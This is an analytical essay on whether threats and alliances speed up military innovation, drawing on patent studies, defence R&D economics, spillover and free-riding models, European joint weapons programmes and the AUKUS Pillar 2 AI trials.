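Most people who argue about slowing a race assume that rivalry speeds up innovation. Political scientists have tested this by comparing many countries over several decades, and some have run a similar test on alliances. The results suggest that threats spur innovation in weapons technology more than alliances do, while both seem to help innovation in the economy as a whole. But the data predate modern AI, and they measure how much countries invent rather than how fast.

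### Counting inventions

Mark Zachary Taylor's theory of creative insecurity predicts that threatened countries innovate more. In *Innovation and Alliances*, Schmid, Brummer and Taylor (2017) tested whether allies of the United States innovate more than other countries. In *Innovation and Threats*, Brummer (2022) tested whether countries with powerful potential enemies do. Brummer's earlier doctoral thesis, *International Relations and National Innovation* (2020), addressed both questions together.

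This research measures innovation by patents and gives more weight to those that later patents cite, because a raw count would give a trivial invention the same weight as an important one. Under a common form of weighting, a patent counts once for itself and once for each citation. A country with 100 patents that nobody cites scores 100, while a country with 50 patents cited ten times each scores 550. The researchers divide by population so that they can compare the Netherlands with the United States, and they take logarithms so that a doubling counts the same whether a country starts with many patents or few.

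For military innovation they use only patents in class W07, the weapons class of Derwent, a commercial index that sorts patents by technology.

### Allies of the United States

Schmid, Brummer and Taylor found that countries allied with the United States produce more innovation across their economies, but they found no such effect for military technology. The first result held across different periods and versions of the statistical model. In his thesis, Brummer also used joint military exercises and official military visits as looser signs of a security partnership.

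Alliances "may substitute for being on the frontier in military technologies", according to Georgia Tech's *Taylor and Schmid's New Publication in the Review of Policy Research* (2017). A country under American protection can buy American weapons and leave its engineers free to work on cars and electronics. Japan after 1945 fits this pattern well. South Korea, also an American ally, fits it less well because it has built a large arms industry.

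Other explanations are possible. Most countries file few weapons patents, so the failure to detect an effect of alliances does not rule out a modest one. The United States also chose many of its allies from among countries that were already industrial and inventive, which could explain the economy-wide result even if alliances had no effect. Or the benefit could come from the trade, investment and student exchanges that often accompany an alliance, which Taylor's 2007 paper had linked to innovation.

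The finding is evidence against the view that allied collaboration sets the pace of military research. If allies pooled their inputs as effectively as Britain and the United States did with the magnetron, one would expect them to file more weapons patents. But an ally that buys a finished American system might field it years before it could have developed its own, without needing any patents. Alliances could therefore shorten fielding time while leaving research unchanged.

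### Countries with powerful enemies

Threat is harder to measure than alliance, since no treaty lists a country's enemies. Brummer's main measure has two steps, which the notes to *Innovation and Threats* set out:

1. He identified potential enemies by comparing countries' alliance ties. A standard score runs from −1, for completely opposed ties, to 1, for identical ones. He took the pairs of countries that matter to each other's security, which usually means neighbours and pairs that include a great power, and found that the median score from 1974 to 2000 was 0.775. Any country that scored below this with another in a given year counted as a potential enemy.
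2. He measured how strong those potential enemies were, using an index of each country's share of the world's population, industry and military strength. If a country had three potential enemies with 12%, 5% and 1% of world power, its threat level would be 18%.

He also used two records of actual hostility, a list of international crises and a list of militarised disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The analysis with the main measure covers 1974 to 2001, and those with crises and disputes run to 2008.

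Brummer found that countries facing greater threats innovate more, both across the economy and in weapons. As with the alliance study, the economy-wide result held across different periods and models. The table compares the two studies.

| What the country has | Innovation across the economy | Innovation in weapons |
|---|---|---|
| An alliance with the United States | More | No detectable effect |
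| Powerful potential enemies | More | More |

The main measure of threat is crude. Because the cut-off is the median, about half of the pairs count as unfriendly, however peaceful the period. The measure could also classify a friendly great power as a threat to a neutral country merely because the two have different allies. Counting crises and disputes avoids these problems but misses threats that never lead to a confrontation, including those that a strong alliance has deterred.

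How leaders see a threat may also matter more than its size. Brummer says scholars still need to study this, and cites research on railways in Japan and China. In that research, Japan adopted and improved railways while China did not, because the two countries saw the connection between railways and foreign danger differently. The same could be true of AI, since American and Chinese officials may each believe the other is further ahead than it is.

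Jon Schmid's doctoral thesis gives domestic conditions a larger role. His "threat-capacity theory" explains a country's military inventions by the threats it faces together with its ability to innovate. According to Georgia Tech's *Congratulations to Jon Schmid for Successfully Defending his Dissertation*, these two factors explain much of the variation in military patents between countries and over time. On this view, a threatened country without good laboratories and engineers would produce few military inventions. Brummer concludes that rivalry and the structure of the international system matter more than domestic institutions, but that is harder to defend if the institutions determine what a country can do about its rivals.

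### Which came first

Many countries, such as South Korea, are both threatened and allied. South Korea's war with North Korea led to its alliance with the United States in 1953. The alliance brought American aid, military training and access to American technology, which helped South Korea to industrialise. As it grew richer, South Korea could build more of its own weapons, which gave North Korea more to fear. Researchers who looked only at the alliance would attribute to it growth that the threat had helped to cause.

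In his thesis, Brummer modelled threats, alliances and innovation as factors that can each affect the other two. He estimated the three relationships together, over short periods and with delays of five and ten years, and concluded that the factors determine one another. So an alliance may be partly the result of a threat, and a country's inventiveness may attract allies or alarm its neighbours.

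This makes the simple comparison in the table less reliable. Brummer's main measure of threat complicates it further because it is built from alliance data. When a country joins an alliance, its list of potential enemies can change even if no other country has become more hostile or friendlier.

Israel and Taiwan, which Brummer examines separately as "deviant" cases, show how hard it is to classify countries as allied or unallied. Israel has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, and Taiwan's lapsed in 1980, but both depend on American weapons and expect some American support. They are threatened states without an ally if only treaties count, but they have a very important ally if arms sales count.

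### What defence research money does

One way past these problems is to study government funding, the most obvious channel through which a threat can affect research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked whether companies spend more or less of their own money on research when the government pays for more.

Government money might "crowd out" private research, for example by paying for engineers whom companies would otherwise have hired. It might instead "crowd in" private research by paying for a laboratory that a company can also use for its own projects, or for research that other companies build on.

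A simple comparison would mislead because governments choose which industries to fund. Funding will look more effective than it is if they favour industries that are already growing, and less effective if they rescue struggling ones. The economists therefore used only changes in funding that military budgets would predict. Suppose a country adds $1 billion to its defence research after a terrorist attack, and aerospace usually gets 40% of such money while textiles get 1%. The predicted increase is $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles, whatever the state of either industry. Economists call such a predictor an instrument.

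The 2020 working-paper version by Moretti and colleagues covers 26 industries in 26 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009. Its central estimate is that a 10% rise in government-funded research leads companies to spend about 5.2% more of their own money on research the next year. The published version gives a range of 5% to 6%. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. In a separate analysis of French companies from 1980 to 2015, the same increase raised a company's own research spending by only 1.2%, with a range that just includes zero. An industry may respond more than a single company because the funded company's rivals also do more research.

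The amount of money a percentage represents depends on who pays for most of the research. The following table uses round numbers and assumes a 5% response when the government raises its funding by 10% in each industry.

| Industry | Companies' research before | Government funding before | Extra government money | Extra company money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half funded by government | $500 million | $500 million | $50 million | $25 million |
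| One-tenth funded by government | $900 million | $100 million | $10 million | $45 million |
| One-hundredth funded by government | $9.9 billion | $100 million | $10 million | $495 million |

The first row resembles American aerospace. In 2002 the government paid for $4.3 billion of its research and companies for $5.3 billion, and the estimate implies that each government dollar led companies to spend about 64 cents more of their own. For the average industry in the sample, the figure was about $6. The third row resembles AI, where companies spend far more than governments. There the same percentage would mean that each government dollar leads companies to spend almost $50 more, which is hard to believe. The estimate probably doesn't hold where the government is a minor customer, so it is a poor guide to how Pentagon money would affect AI research.

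Moretti and colleagues also checked whether weapons purchases had the same effect, since a company that expects large orders might do more research without a grant. They found no link between private research and either military pay or non-research purchases. They note that large increases in procurement usually buy existing technology. Most of the Pentagon's 2027 request would buy computing centres, drones and other equipment, which could speed up fielding without giving companies much reason to do more research. Computing centres may be an exception, because researchers can use them too.

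Their study fits the view that rivalry speeds up research, but its estimate combines the effects of rivalry, alliance and domestic politics, because defence research budgets in the sample changed for all three reasons. American defence research fell from over 0.8% of GDP in the late 1980s to 0.45% in 2001, after the Cold War, and rose again after the attacks of 11 September. Japan started a surveillance satellite programme after North Korean missile tests. But German spending picked up after Germany and its ally France founded a joint military agency in 1996, and Spanish spending rose after a conservative government came to power the same year.

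### Spillovers to other countries

Moretti and colleagues also found that government-funded research in one country raises private research in the same industry elsewhere. When the United States pays for more chemical research, German chemical companies do more of their own. The size of the effect depends on how closeness between countries is defined. A 10% rise in government-funded research across the other countries goes with 1.5% more private research at home if closeness means similar income, and 9.1% more if it means similar patents.

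Company-funded research had no such effect abroad, and foreign competitors sometimes responded by doing less research. The economists suggest that governments may require publication more often or fund more basic research. Neither explanation applies very well to military AI, where governments classify much of their work and companies pay for most of the research behind the models.

Allies should benefit from these spillovers, but an alliance may not be necessary. The economists measured closeness by factors such as income, distance and technology, and did not test for treaties. Most of the countries were American allies, and China, the country that matters most here, is not a member of the OECD, so we cannot tell from the data whether a rival would gain as much. There is some reason to think a rival would gain too. In *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, Schmid (2017) compared patents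 and found that later inventions build on military technology at about the same rate as on civilian technology, contrary to the usual view that secrecy and defence regulations limit its spread.

The economists estimate that the rise in American defence research after the 11 September attacks added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the United States, too small a gain to justify starting an arms race for economic reasons.

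### Evidence that threats slow innovation

Two other studies suggest the opposite. *Crowding Out Innovation* (2026) found that unexpected increases in American defence spending are followed by less research by companies, and later by fewer, less novel and less valuable inventions. It suggests this happens because the government borrows to pay for the increases and so competes with companies for lenders' money. The decline was larger among companies that depend on outside finance or have poor credit ratings.

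This need not contradict Moretti and colleagues, who looked specifically at research funding and did not count the cost of raising the money. A government can stimulate research in the industries it funds while raising borrowing costs for other companies. If Congress borrowed to pay for a large military budget, a small AI company that relies on investors would probably suffer more than Amazon or Microsoft.

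The second study matched companies' patents with an index of geopolitical risk from the US Federal Reserve. According to ASIS International's *How Geopolitical Risk Derails Innovation*, a 1% rise in the index cut the number of patents a company filed the next year by 0.18%. Companies especially avoided new, fast-changing technologies, and threats had a larger effect than hostile acts.

Brummer's results concern countries over periods of up to ten years, while this study covers companies one year later. Perhaps companies become cautious when danger rises, and government programmes make up for it later. The response could also depend on whom the danger affects, since a company that fears for its foreign sales has reason to cut research, while a government that fears invasion has reason to fund more.

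### Applying the results to military AI

**Patent counts leave out much of the work.** Secrecy affects patents as well as papers, since the American government can forbid an inventor to publish a patent application. Software is also harder to patent than machinery, and AI companies tend to protect their models by keeping them private. Much of what they do patent would fall outside the weapons class. A patent office would probably class Maven's image-recognition software as computing, for example. A country could therefore lead in military AI and have few weapons patents.

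Brummer's data on crises and disputes stop in 2008 and those on research spending in 2009, before neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012. The power index used to measure threat includes steel production and soldiers but not chips or data centres. In some of the countries, the share of research paid for by governments also fell over the period. Governments pay for an even smaller share of AI research, so a threat that prompts them to act may influence it less than it influenced research then.

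Threat and wealth may share causes. During the Cold War, Western Europe was rich, highly educated and close to the Soviet bloc. Its many patents might have had more to do with its universities and factories than with the Soviet threat. Brummer tried to account for domestic institutions, and comparing different periods helps a little, but some doubt will remain because researchers can't randomly assign threats to countries.

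A state can do more research without doing it faster, and patent counts and spending figures don't measure how long research, development or fielding takes. Brummer says that his study concerns innovation and that the spread of a technology is a separate matter.

A closer test of speed would follow a single threat and the technology developed to counter it. Jon Schmid began this work in his thesis, which offers preliminary evidence that inventors developed ways to counter roadside bombs in response to the deaths the bombs caused. The war in Ukraine could provide a similar test for AI. Researchers could compare when Russian jamming became severe in each part of the front with when units there first received self-guiding drones, but they would need records that both armies currently have good reason to keep secret.

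## When sharing research raises effort and when it lowers it

If a Ukrainian company finds a better way to guide drones through jamming, its competitors and companies in allied countries can often copy part of the idea. The same research then helps more companies, but there may be less of it, because a company has less reason to invest if others will share the benefit or if it expects to copy their work. Economists have worked out which effect is larger when two companies compete, and part of their answer also applies to allied states.

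### Two companies that compete

The economists d'Aspremont and Jacquemin set out the standard model in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Two companies sell the same product, and each does research to make it more cheaply. Research that cuts one company's cost per unit by *x* also cuts its competitor's by a share *s* of *x* (β in the paper). This share ranges from 0, where nothing leaks, to 1, where the competitor gains as much as the company that did the work. Returns diminish, so doubling the cut takes four times as much research money.

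The companies first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. These formulas give the research each company does, measured by the cost cut *x*:

- **Competing:** *x* = *M*(2 − *s*) / [4.5*bg* − (2 − *s*)(1 + *s*)]
- **Cooperating:** *x* = *M*(1 + *s*) / [4.5*bg* − (1 + *s*)²]

Companies that cooperate choose the research that maximises their combined profit, but still compete for customers afterwards. *M* is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of a unit before any research, *b* is how much the price drops with each extra unit on the market, and *g* (the economists' γ) is how steeply research costs rise. The correction by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), published under the same title, changes some results about companies that also sell together, but not these formulas.

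The formulas differ only in that 1 + *s* replaces 2 − *s*, and 1 + *s* is larger when *s* is above one half. Suppose *b* is 1. When a company's unit cost falls by 1, it sells two-thirds of a unit more and its competitor sells a third of a unit less. At an *s* of 0.2, research that cuts company A's cost by 1 also cuts company B's by 0.2. B sells 0.13 more because of its own lower cost and 0.33 less because of A's, a net loss of 0.2. At an *s* of 0.8, B has a net gain of 0.2. Companies that cooperate take these effects on each other into account and competitors don't, so companies that cooperate do less research than competitors in the first case and more in the second. At an *s* of one half, B's gain and loss cancel out.

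The table shows the results when *M* is 100, *b* is 1 and *g* is 2. Its last row covers companies that also act as a single seller.

| Arrangement | Research each, *s* = 0.2 | Units sold, *s* = 0.2 | Research each, *s* = 0.8 | Units sold, *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete in research and sales | 26 | 88 | 18 | 88 |
| Cooperate in research only | 16 | 79 | 31 | 104 |
| Cooperate in research and sales | 18 | 61 | 38 | 84 |

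Less research does not always mean slower progress. Competing companies do a third less research when *s* is 0.8 than when it is 0.2, but each gains more from the other's work, so their costs still fall by 32 and they sell just as much.

Other economists have extended the result about one half from two companies to a wide class of markets with few sellers. But d'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their own analysis "very partial", and their model covers how much research companies do, not how long it takes. It bears on speed only if more effort brings results sooner.

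### From companies to allies

In a military version of the model, two allied states replace the companies, and *s* is the share of each state's research that the other can use. Unlike the companies, for which *s* is fixed, allies can change it through security rules, export licences and contracts. Suppose two states agree to share everything, raising *s* from 0.2 to 1. If they still set their research budgets separately, each cuts its research from 26 to 14, and costs fall by 29 instead of 32. If they also set the budgets together, each does 40 and costs fall by 80. Sharing results without agreeing on how much research each state will do therefore lowers costs far less, but it is much easier for governments to sign such an agreement.

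Allied armies, moreover, do not compete with each other. The British army loses nothing when Australian drones improve, and may gain. If the model's two companies each sold only in their own country, neither would harm the other, and cooperation would raise research at any *s* above zero. At an *s* of 0.2, research would rise from 36 to 47.

But allied companies compete for exports. A government that pays for drone research partly to help its manufacturers sell abroad fits the first model, where it gains from sharing only if spillovers are already large. Real allies probably fall between the two cases, so cooperation could raise their research even when *s* is below one half, but not when it is close to zero.

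### Free riding on protection

Allies also share protection itself, which has no equivalent in the companies' market. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treated an alliance's defence as a public good, which benefits every member whether or not it has paid. One ally's defence spending then works like extra income for the others, and they spend some of the gain on other things.

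Suppose a country has an income of 100 and wants to spend a tenth of its resources on defence. Alone, it spends 10. If it gains an ally that spends 5 on defence, its resources are in effect 105, and it wants 10.5 of defence. The ally already provides 5, so the country spends only 5.5 of its own. The ally's 5 adds just 0.5 to the country's total defence, and the other 4.5 goes to schools or tax cuts.

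If the ally is instead twice as rich and has the same tastes, it spends 20. That is more than the small country wants, so the small country spends nothing. The two together then have less defence than if each had kept spending what it spent alone. Olson and Zeckhauser called a similar pair Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested whether larger economies spend a larger share of their income on defence, using the 14 NATO members with armed forces in 1964. They tended to, with shares ranging from 9% in the United States to 1.7% in Luxembourg. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Portugal accounts for much of the mismatch, and without it the correlation would be about 0.73. It was one of the poorest members but spent 7.7%, more than any ally except the United States. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola,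 so its army served a purpose that the alliance did not share. Olson and Zeckhauser expected such private benefits to reduce free riding. They also concluded that allies who distrust each other may spend more, since each also arms against the other.

They made another exception for all-out war, when a country may put everything it gains into defence. The United States kept adding strength to the Allied side from 1941 to 1944, but Britain did not cut back its own war effort.

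Later studies support part of the theory. *Free-riding in alliances*, which covers 1956 to 1988, found that most of the smaller NATO members free rode on American spending, but that the smallest were no worse than the others. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, studied 27 members and estimated that when all of a member's allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, the member cuts its own by 0.21 to 0.31% over 15 years. In the example with the ally that spends 5, the small country would cut its spending by 0.8%. So free riding seems to be real, but slow and fairly modest. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* finds little consensus on whether alliances affect military spending overall, partly because states that are able to fight make attractive allies.

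### Free riding on research

Research differs from protection because its owner can withhold it. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that once NATO defended Germany and France, defending Belgium as well cost almost nothing, so no one could sensibly threaten to leave Belgium out. The United States can easily leave an ally out of a research programme, as it did to Britain in 1946, and could use that power to demand a contribution. Free riding on research is therefore partly the larger ally's choice, unlike free riding on deterrence.

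Studies of free riding mostly use total defence spending, so the evidence on research is indirect. *Disaggregated defense spending* (Becker, Benson and colleagues, 2024) found that the tendency to free ride depends on the kind of spending. *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (George and Sandler, 2024) comes closest to testing this for research, comparing four kinds of spending from 1991 to 2022. It found that allies free rode most on equipment, which NATO defines to include research on major weapons, and least on infrastructure such as bases, where one country's spending can hardly replace another's.

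Free riding on equipment fell after 2014. That year Russia seized Crimea, and NATO's members agreed at their Wales summit to aim to spend 20% of their defence budgets on major equipment and the research behind it. Either event could explain the change. A target that every ally accepts works much like the joint research decision in the spillover model, while a greater threat fits Olson and Zeckhauser's wartime exception. George and Sandler found little sign that the allies generally spent more when Russia did, although those nearest to Russia raised some kinds of spending after 2014. This slightly favours the target as the explanation, but the two events happened in the same year, so the data cannot really separate their effects. Equipment budgets also go mostly to purchases, so research spending could have changed differently.

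European figures count research separately, with some gaps. EU members spent €17 billion on defence research and development in 2025, 24% more than in 2024 after inflation, according to the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026). Total defence spending rose by 20% and equipment purchases by 26%. The agency expects research and development spending to reach €20 billion in 2026. So European governments have not cut research in response to one another's larger budgets, at least not during the present alarm about Russia.

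Their research is also concentrated in a few countries, as Olson and Zeckhauser would predict. But those countries have most of Europe's large arms companies, which may be enough to explain the concentration. Some governments count research on major weapons as equipment, so comparisons between countries are unreliable.

There is less evidence that Europeans do the research together. EU members' funding for defence research and technology, the early part of research and development, was €6.5 billion in 2025. Members aim to spend 20% of such funding on joint European projects but remain below that target, and only nine of the 27 reported what they spent on these projects. The European Defence Fund, which pays for cross-border projects, offered a little over €1 billion in its 2025 call, including €460 million for research.

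Companies may respond differently from governments, as the spillovers that Moretti and colleagues measured suggest.

### Partners who may become rivals

Allies may also hold back because they worry about what a partner will do with its gains. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states want gains for themselves but worry even more that a partner will gain more than they do, because today's partner may attack them later. He thought no organisation could remove that worry. He was replying to scholars he called liberal institutionalists, who thought that states want the largest gain for themselves, so treaties and organisations that catch cheats should be enough to make them cooperate.

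Technology shared with an ally can later be used against the country that shared it. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, its wartime ally. Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15 fighter, which was fighting British and American forces in Korea four years later.

Such a worry could stop a project that benefits both sides. Suppose joint research would be worth 10 to state A and 16 to state B, and A subtracts from its own gain a multiple of B's 6-point advantage. If the multiple is 0.5, A values the project at 7 and joins. If it is 2, A values the project at −2 and refuses, even though joining would bring it a gain of 10.

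Grieco expected states to care little about a partner gaining more than they do if the two have promised to defend each other, and to care a lot if they are antagonists. His theory therefore explains why the United States shares little military research with China better than it explains disputes inside NATO. He also expected cooperation to be harder where industrial gains have military uses, because an unequal gain then matters both commercially and militarily. Much of military AI is dual-use, so an ally that learns to train better target-recognition software may use the same skills to win civilian customers.

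According to *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less among several. Suppose a joint project gives A a gain of 10 and B a gain of 16, and both fear a third state that gains nothing. A falls 6 behind B but moves 10 ahead of the state it fears. For this reason, Australia can probably accept that America gains more from AUKUS.

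States may also fear dependence. The Open University's *China and the USA* explains that when one state relies on its partner much more than the partner relies on it, the partner can use this to put pressure on it. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models gave even close allies a concrete reason for this fear, and a reason to do more research of their own. Olson and Zeckhauser thought mistrust could lead states to do this.

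### Data, models and weapons

In their 1990 correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin listed what makes *s* large or small. General research spills over more than work on a specific product, and standard products absorb other people's results more easily than unusual ones. Contracts also affect *s*, and partners who merge their laboratories can raise it to 1. Military AI includes work with high *s* and work with low *s*, so the theory makes different predictions for different parts of the field.

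**Shared data.** Drone footage is easy to copy and one army's footage can help several others, so spillovers are large once allies open their archives. If each ally still decides alone how much to contribute, the theory predicts that they will contribute too little. Armies at war will record video anyway because they need it to fight, but they are more likely to neglect the tedious work of labelling it. The allies could agree that each will label a certain number of hours and give access only to those who do. Concern about relative gains could still hinder such an agreement. Experience of Russian jamming is one of the rarest things Ukrainian companies can sell abroad, and a partner that trains on Ukrainian footage could become their competitor.

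An army that buys access to an American AI model can use it without learning how to build one, so the spillover helps its soldiers much more than its researchers. An ally in this position resembles Little Atlantis and has little reason to pay for a rival model unless it fears losing access. Building one would waste some effort repeating what American companies have already done, but it would protect the ally from another order like June's.

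Joint research should add most to methods for testing whether a model will fail on unfamiliar images, because every ally needs them and no company earns much by keeping them secret. Little is lost if each navy adapts a general model to its own sonar, since few others could use that work.

When allies design a weapon together, they normally set one budget, and their contract is supposed to let the partners use all the results. With full sharing, the formula for companies that cooperate in both research and sales gives 50 units of research each, more than any figure in the table. But companies that sell jointly have reason to sell fewer units at a higher price. In the table they sell 84 when *s* is 0.8, while companies that cooperate only in research sell 104. Armies might then get better drones but not enough of them, unless the governments, as the customers, insist on larger orders.

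Common interfaces, such as those AUKUS wants for underwater drones, make it easier for companies to use a competitor's improvements. A company that expects its work to benefit competitors may invest less, so governments that impose a common standard may need to fund more of the research themselves.

It is hard to force companies by contract to share what they would rather keep. Partners in a joint weapon often compete for the next one, so each may bring its second-best methods to the project. The actual *s* is then low while the budget is still joint, and in the table each side's research falls from 26 to 16 or 18 under those conditions.

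## Do joint programmes deliver faster than national ones?

Allies who share the cost of a weapon also have to make decisions about it together, and joint weapons programmes have a reputation for running late. Most of the evidence concerns aircraft, missiles and ships, which European countries have built together since the 1960s. The record for military AI is much shorter and comes mostly from AUKUS Pillar 2.

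### Partners and delay

In the 1970s a French official proposed a rule of thumb that a joint programme takes as long as a national one multiplied by the cube root of the number of partners, and that its development cost is multiplied by the square root. If one country could develop a missile in ten years, two would need 12.6 years, three 14.4 and four 15.9. *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain* (Matthews and Al-Saadi, 2021) calls this a "back-of-an-envelope" formula.

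The cost half of the rule fits British figures well. The table uses estimates from *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a review by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. A value of 100 is the cost of developing the same kind of equipment nationally.

| Programme | Partners | Estimated total cost | Cost by the rule | Cost to each partner if they share equally |
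|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter aircraft | 4 | 196 | 200 | 49 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 | 60 |
| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 161 | 173 | 54 |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 | 72 |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 | 71 |

Officials made these estimates when they approved the programmes, and the fit is so close that some officials may have used the rule to produce them. Still, the last column shows why governments accept partners. Four countries might together spend nearly twice as much as one would alone, but each would spend only half as much, which matters more than speed to a country that cannot afford a national programme.

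The auditors surveyed 36 programmes in which Britain was buying equipment with partners and found that they had slipped by 28 months on average. Programme managers attributed 11 of those months to cooperation, which suggests that most of the delay would have happened anyway.

The 11 months could be an overestimate, because managers have a reason to blame foreign partners for delays. It could also be an underestimate, because slippage counts only the time lost against a plan and leaves out any extra years the planners had already allowed for negotiation.

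Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, tested whether development takes longer with more partners and found no evidence that it does. Their sample was small, and they had trouble getting data. Most of their work also compares joint programmes with one another, so the first partner could still add a lot of time and later ones little. They did compare Airbus, a European joint venture, with the American company Boeing, and reached a similar conclusion. But airlines in different countries want much the same airliner, which is less true of air forces.

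The delays that British managers blamed on cooperation had more to do with organisation than engineering. The managers attributed 110 months of delay across seven programmes to waiting for partners to approve or fund the next phase, and another 78 months across six to industrial arrangements. Britain, France and Italy, for example, had a new company set up to build an anti-aircraft missile system for their frigates. The company had no other commercial purpose, and its weakness delayed the system by 19 months.

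Changing plans was also expensive. In 1993 Germany cut its order for artillery-locating radars from 28 to 5, which raised the price of each by a quarter. The partners took 42 months to negotiate a cheaper programme and get it approved. But shared commitments can keep a programme going. Britain decided not to buy the Long Range TRIGAT anti-tank missile but kept paying towards its development, because leaving would have cost more.

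Joint research has a better record than joint development. The British ministry estimated that it spent about £40 million a year on joint research programmes and received technology worth about £200 million, roughly the return expected if five equal partners pooled their money and each could use all the results. Officials could also quickly arrange meetings and exchanges of papers, which cost almost nothing and brought in information that the ministry valued at £280 million a year. These valuations depend on how relevant the ministry judged the research to be. Even so, they suggest that allies can speed up each other's research more easily than they can design a product together.

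### The Eurofighter's left and right wings

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain agreed to develop the Eurofighter Typhoon in 1985. It first flew in 1994 and entered service in 2003, more than a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved. The partners had designed it to fight Soviet aircraft over central Europe.

The partners spent a year agreeing how the aircraft should perform and three more deciding which parts could use existing designs. Two other joint programmes, a NATO frigate and a short-range air-to-air missile, set aside no time for this step, and both collaborations collapsed when the partners discovered fundamental disagreements.

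The Eurofighter's work-sharing is harder to defend. Under a principle called *juste retour*, or fair return, each country's industry gets a share of the work that matches its share of the aircraft ordered. Italy makes the left wing and Spain the right one. Matthews and Al-Saadi describe what this meant for particular parts:

- **Flight controls.** A British company offered to develop the system alone, met the technical requirements and was much cheaper. Work-sharing rules meant the contract had to go to a consortium.
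- **Cockpit display.** Britain produced the drawings, factories in three other places abroad built the subsystems, and the parts then came back to Britain for assembly and testing.
- **Testing.** When Marconi, the British company in charge of testing, found a faulty foreign component, it had to send it back to the country it came from. The repaired part then started the tests again.

A fault that one factory might have fixed on the spot could therefore cross a border twice. But the economist Keith Hartley thinks the aircraft's engine is much better than any single company would have made, because the partners' engineers shared what they knew.

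It is hard to say how much of the Eurofighter's 18 years from agreement to service came from having partners. The end of the Cold War reduced the urgency, and German worries about cost led the partners to redefine what they wanted. National fighters of the same generation were not obviously faster. France left the Eurofighter project in 1985 to build the Rafale alone, and the French air force had no operational squadron until 2006. If the cube-root rule held, the Rafale should have been ready years before the Eurofighter. The American F-22 entered service in 2005, 24 years after its first requirement. Sweden's Gripen, a lighter and simpler aircraft, took about 15 years.

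### AUKUS trials, 2023 and 2024

AUKUS began in September 2021 and held its first joint AI trial on 28 April 2023 at Upavon airfield in southern England. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023), it was the first time the three countries had put jointly developed AI on one another's drones for a reconnaissance mission.

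The drones looked for military vehicles, including British Warriors, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc, according to Forces News' *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). The teams retrained the recognition models in flight, so that the software could learn new targets, and moved models between the drones of different countries. The partners called both world firsts. Retraining in flight could help the software keep up with an enemy's changing camouflage. Officials said the teams updated the models "quickly", which is too vague to compare with a national programme.

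Later in 2023 the partners tested robotic vehicles in Australia against jamming and other attacks. In December their defence ministers said they would put common AI algorithms on patrol aircraft such as the P-8, to process data from each other's sonar buoys. This is probably the closest early Pillar 2 work on AI came to fielding, though it is unclear how many aircraft use the algorithms.

The partners linked more steps in 2024, at exercises run by the US Army. A British drone searched for opposing forces and changed its route as data came in, while a second drone took detailed pictures to confirm what the first had found. An officer in the command post checked the result and authorised an Australian drone to carry out a simulated strike, according to GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems*. The US Air Force's research laboratory planned wider distribution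 of the map software that connected the drones.

The American official in charge, Kimberly Sablon, said the partners could now use any combination of the three countries' data, models and drones. Before, each country had trained its own model on its own data for its own aircraft. If each contributes one dataset, one model and one type of drone, the number of possible combinations rises from 3 to 27. Most would be useless, but an army could pick the best model for the enemy it faced, even one built by an ally.

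Both trials are good evidence that allies can share AI quickly once they have decided to, but weak evidence about fielding, because researchers and selected soldiers ran them under favourable conditions. The Upavon trial used vehicles that an opponent would have no reason to hide, including one from a hire company, so the data were probably easy to share.

### Licence-free trade, with exceptions

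American arms-export law was one of the main obstacles to going further. Until 2024, an American company generally needed permission under the ITAR rules to send military equipment or related technical data to an Australian or British partner. That August, the State Department changed the rules so that, from 1 September, approved companies and agencies in the three countries could exchange most such items without a separate licence. Australia and Britain loosened their own rules to match.

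The change came nearly three years after AUKUS was announced. Technologies on an exclusion list, including some long-range missile technology, still need licences, although ministers want to shorten the list. The exemption also covers only approved users in the three countries, so it does not help an American company that wants to work with a Ukrainian drone maker.

### From demonstrations to payloads

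By 2025 several analysts had grown impatient with AUKUS Pillar 2. In a CSIS report cited in The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused*, Abraham Denmark, who helped to set up AUKUS in the Biden administration, and Charles Edel called the programme's priority technologies "too broad and unfocused". The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* blames the way the programme began. The submarine pillar has a detailed plan that runs to 2053, whereas Pillar 2 started with a list of promising technologies and no specified military need.

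*Patience please AUKUS Pillar 2 is indeed making progress*, from the same Sydney institute, the United States Studies Centre, disagrees. It argues that people are wrong to look for a new AUKUS-branded weapon, and that Pillar 2 has already aligned the three countries' regulations and made equipment in service interchangeable. This is a fair point about the 2024 export change, which could speed up many programmes that have nothing to do with AUKUS. But to show that Pillar 2 makes the allies faster, its supporters would need evidence that units are getting equipment sooner because of it.

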